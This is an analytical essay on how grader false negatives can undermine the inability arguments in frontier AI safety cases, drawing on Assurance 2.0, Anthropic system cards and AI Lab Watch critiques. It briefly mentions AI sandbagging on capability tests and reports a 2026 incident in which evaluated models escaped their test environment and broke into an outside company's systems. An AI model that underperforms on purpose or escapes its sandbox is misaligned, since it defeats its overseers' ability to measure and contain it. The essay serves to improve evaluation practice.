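Goemans and colleagues say little about scoring mistakes. Besides the general review for material errors, they want independent reviewers to read the transcripts of individual runs. The reviewers might well notice a success graded as a failure, but their task at that stage is to judge whether the evaluators tried hard enough to draw out the system's skills.

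The template includes eight defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the system does badly on, and another is that combined scores may miss real capability. None covers a grader marking a correct attempt as a failure. The template gives weak elicitation and sandbagging as the only two explanations for a score that understates a system's capability. Goemans and colleagues assume, without evidence, that there are no other important ones. A false negative is a third explanation, and it differs from both because the system has already shown the skill.

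The omission is reasonable when the test is to find a random flag, because the system either finds it or doesn't. It becomes a gap when a developer reuses the argument for a biology test graded by an LLM.

### Grader error as a defeater

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) asked how sure a decision-maker could be of the template's conclusion. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's general method for safety cases. The method's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), reports that conventional assurance cases had worked poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

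The developer first builds a positive argument, in which evidence supports the lowest claims and each higher claim follows logically from those below it. Challengers then search for defeaters. Because developers have a motive to find their own systems safe, Barrett and colleagues want some challengers to come from outside the company. Each defeater needs its own investigation, which either refutes or sustains it. If it is sustained, the developer has to either change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining doubt is minor and explicitly accept the risk. Until then, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported.

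By that rule, one open doubt about the grader leaves the whole inability argument unsupported, however low the score. But Barrett and colleagues didn't raise this doubt. Their checklist of possible defeaters mentions scoring only in an example about schedules, where a developer doubles its estimate of the time needed to validate a scoring rule. They also say the template's claim that the system scored no higher than the apprentice baseline follows deductively from its evidence, so its probability given that evidence is 1.

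Whether they are right depends on what "score" means. If it means the result the grader reported, the claim is certain once someone has checked the records, but the inference from a low score to a lack of skill becomes uncertain. If it means the share of tasks the system really solved, the claim itself is uncertain. A safety case that uses the first meaning to establish the claim and the second to draw the conclusion equivocates, which is one of the fallacies on the checklist.

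The wording of the defeater also matters. "The grader missed some successes" is true of almost every grader and refutes very little. A version that investigators could settle would be:

> The grader marked so many real successes as failures that the true success rate is at or above the threshold.

The following evidence would bear on it:

| Evidence | What it would establish | What it would leave open |
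|---|---|---|
| The critical sensitivity for this score and threshold | How many successes the grader would have to miss to reverse the conclusion | Whether it missed that many |
| Counts of all four grading outcomes on the tested system's own attempts | Sensitivity and specificity, with intervals | Correct solutions that the human experts also reject |
| A blind review of randomly chosen failures across many tasks | An upper limit on the missed-success share | A rare miss on one of the hardest tasks |
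| Valid solutions by several different methods, put through the grader | Whether the rule or rubric depends on one method | Methods that nobody has thought of |
| A trial of disputed solutions on a practice target | Whether they work | Plans that are too dangerous to try |

In the earlier example with 100 attempts, the score was 22% and specificity was 96%. With a threshold of 30%, the conclusion fails if sensitivity is 0.64 or lower. The review estimated sensitivity at 0.76 from only 25 real successes, so the lower limit at 95% confidence is about 0.58 and the defeater is still open. If the evaluators had labelled 75 successes and the grader had recognised the same share, the lower limit would be about 0.66, just enough to refute the defeater, leaving aside chance variation in the score itself.

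A second piece of evidence adds most when it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues give the formula for this, where C is the claim and E₁ and E₂ are the two pieces of evidence:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

Suppose a low score makes an evaluator 80% sure that a system is incapable, and a review of the failures then finds no missed successes. If the system is incapable, the review would find none 95% of the time. If the system is capable and the grader missed its successes, a reviewer who tried the solutions might still find none 10% of the time, while one who followed the grader's flawed answer key might find none 90% of the time. Finding none therefore raises the evaluator's confidence to 97% with the first reviewer, but only to 81% with the second.

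### Putting a number on the doubt

Assurance 2.0 also has two methods for combining the probabilities of separate claims, the simpler of which multiplies them. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small part of the cyber argument, about how quickly a developer could detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline. That part had seven components, and each needed a confidence of about 99.3% for the part as a whole to reach 95%. By the same method, a developer who is 90% sure that grader error did not hide a threshold crossing can be at most 90% sure of the inability argument, even if everything else in it is certain.

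A panel of 50 simulated experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, estimated the probability that each of the template's defeaters would be sustained, revising its forecasts over up to five rounds. The panel gave a 68% chance that combined scores miss real capability. Ten repetitions produced similar answers, which shows that the method is repeatable but not that 68% is right.

Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the combined figures to compare versions of an argument, not as absolute probabilities. Grader error should still be one of the easier doubts to quantify, because an evaluator can count how often a grader rejects correct answers, whereas no experiment can test whether executives will shut down a profitable product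 in an emergency.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. A developer who refutes the grader defeater for one model would have to reopen it for the next and count the grader's false negatives again, because the new model's correct solutions may look different.

### The grounds for current inability claims

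Anthropic's 2026 system cards contain several conclusions that a model lacks a given capability. CB-2 is the company's threshold for chemical and biological capability that could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons.

| Model and date of card | Conclusion | Grounds given in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8, May | Does not advance the capability frontier | Comparison with Anthropic's most capable model |
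| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, July | Below the threshold for automated AI research | Comparable to Mythos 5, and not close to substituting for research staff |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Below CB-2, "with some uncertainty" | Falls short of replacing rare expert talent |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Below CB-2, and no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI | Only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 and several of the same weaknesses, plus internal measures of pace |

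Most of these conclusions rely on a comparison with another model. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes the same reasoning in the biology assessment of Opus 4.7, which was weaker than Mythos, a model Anthropic had already been comfortable with. Such comparisons still hold if the grader is equally strict with both models, but Anthropic has to judge the first model in the chain without a comparison. If graders missed some of that model's successes, the error carries over to every later model that Anthropic clears by comparison.

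In *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 evaluations, the conclusion that the model was below CB-2 rested largely on human judgment. The model scored 0.81 and 0.94 on long-form virology tasks, so low scores there were not the reason. More than a dozen experts probed the model and gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4. In another trial, the assessors judged no plan to be both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. The main false-negative risk is therefore that an expert rejects a workable plan.

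For AI research, automatic graders may matter even less. Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests are saturated (models already pass nearly all of them) and that Anthropic is relying on "vibes". If he is right, there are few failing grades that could be wrong. The claim that the model is incapable depends instead on how staff measure its contribution to their work, which can also miss capabilities.

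Anthropic states its conclusions on these risks in the opening summaries of both September cards, but gives no error rate for any grader there. The appendix to its Claude Opus 4.5 card includes the grader prompt for BrowseComp-Plus, a browsing benchmark, but not for the virology tasks, where readers would have more reason to want it. Carter Musheno of CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) that developers should disclose enough about their methods and limitations for outsiders to audit them, without publishing anything that enables misuse. A table of the four grading outcomes would meet both conditions, because it would contain nothing about how to make a weapon.

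Developers find and publish false negatives when a low score is bad for business. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.5, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes a customer-service test that the model failed because its way of helping the customer was "unanticipated". The company presented this as creative problem solving, though its system card described the behaviour as exploiting a loophole. A model that solves a weapons test in an unanticipated way could also be marked as failing, but no one would have the same commercial incentive to correct the mark.

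Auditing the grader need not take much work. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations and had a model check them for sandbagging and refusals, according to the system card as Mowshowitz quotes it. People could audit the grader by reading the failed attempts in the same sample.

The more independent external testing is of the developer, the better it can catch grading errors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release, and the card describes external findings as consistent with the company's view of the model's research capabilities. Such agreement would be good evidence against a grading error if the evaluators wrote new tasks and graded them separately, but evaluators who reused the developer's tasks and answer keys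 could repeat the error.

### Criticism of company evaluation reports

In 2025, AI Lab Watch argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results and a safety conclusion but mostly didn't explain how they got from one to the other. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat the expert baseline on three of its four biology tests, but the company didn't explain why it still considered the model below its "High" threshold. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological capabilities but shared only the results of six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. OpenAI's Deep Research solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, but readers couldn't tell what score would have worried the company.

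The other half of the criticism concerns elicitation. DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts. Outside researchers who repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation raised one result from 5% to 100%. Grader error hardly comes up, although AI Lab Watch mentions systems that fail because they format an answer incorrectly. Such a failure is due to an overly strict checker if the answer was otherwise right, and to weak elicitation if it wasn't.

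Without these explanations, readers also can't tell whether grader error affected the conclusion, even if they know the grader's exact error rates. If there is no threshold, there is no critical sensitivity to compare those rates with. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from later that year, partly fixed this by giving numerical rule-out thresholds.

### Thresholds low enough to absorb the error

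A developer could accept that graders miss successes and reply that the thresholds already allow for it. Goemans and colleagues propose conservative thresholds because attackers may have better supporting software than the evaluators and may have private data for further training. The same margin could also cover grading errors if it is large enough for all three problems together.

Suppose the threshold is half the success rate that would be dangerous. Suppose also that better software would raise the system's success rate by a factor of 1.5, and that the grader recognises only 70% of successes. The margin covers either problem alone. Together they make the test understate the success rate the system could reach by a factor of 2.1 (1.5 / 0.7), so a system that scores just below the threshold is already dangerous. A developer who cites the margin separately in answer to each defeater therefore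 counts it twice.

No realistic margin is large enough to offset the error from a checker that always rejects a system's usual method. Low thresholds are also a problem in practice because good models cross them, and a margin protects the conclusion only if the developer keeps to the threshold after that happens. In an example from AI Lab Watch, Anthropic considered one biology test saturated for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and no longer valid for ruling out danger. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic reported that they were below the test's threshold, without mentioning the earlier judgment.

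### Benchmarks as upper bounds

In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR argued that agents rarely do as well in the real world as on benchmarks. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR had also found little or no productivity gain when experienced open-source developers used AI tools in early 2025. It therefore treated benchmark results as rough upper bounds on real ability and worried less about underestimates.

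The argument needs the real-world shortfall to be at least as large as the grading error. Suppose a system's real-world success rate is g times its true rate on the benchmark, and the grader has sensitivity s and never passes a failed attempt. The score is then an upper bound on the real-world rate only when s is at least g. If a system does 60% as well outside the benchmark, a grader that recognises 80% of successes gives a score above the real-world rate, but one that recognises only half gives a score below it.

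Studies in biology provide some evidence that AI helps people more with writing protocols than with carrying them out. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure. The models dated from mid-2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

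The defence looks much weaker in cybersecurity. An exploit that works on a realistic practice target may work on a real one, and an attacker can choose the easiest of many victims. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A single incident doesn't establish a success rate, but in this case the models succeeded despite the messiness of a real network.

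METR's claim was also narrower than the defence, because its evaluation explicitly excluded misuse and biological weapons. An evaluator who applies the argument to those risks needs separate evidence of a shortfall in those areas.

### Precaution when a threshold cannot be ruled out

The last defence is for developers to treat a threshold as reached whenever they can't rule it out, so that doubt about the grader leads to more protection. Anthropic does something like this with CB-1, its lower threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons. It treats Opus 5.5 as having that capability and applies safeguards accordingly. Assurance 2.0 applies the same principle by treating a claim with an open defeater as unsupported by default.

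In practice, this requires the developer to notice the doubt. If nobody has measured the grader's sensitivity, the developer may sincerely believe it has ruled out the capability, and so never take the precaution.

It also has to apply at the threshold in question. Anthropic had doubts about both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 at CB-2 but still concluded that they were below the threshold. That conclusion may well be correct, but it is a best estimate that doesn't rule out either model having reached the threshold, so a moderate grading error could change it.

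Safeguards reduce the harm that could result if a capability judgment is wrong. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, regardless of its view on CB-2. But vetted users can get the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. With these users, safety depends more on the judgment that the model can't replace a rare expert, and on the grading behind that judgment.
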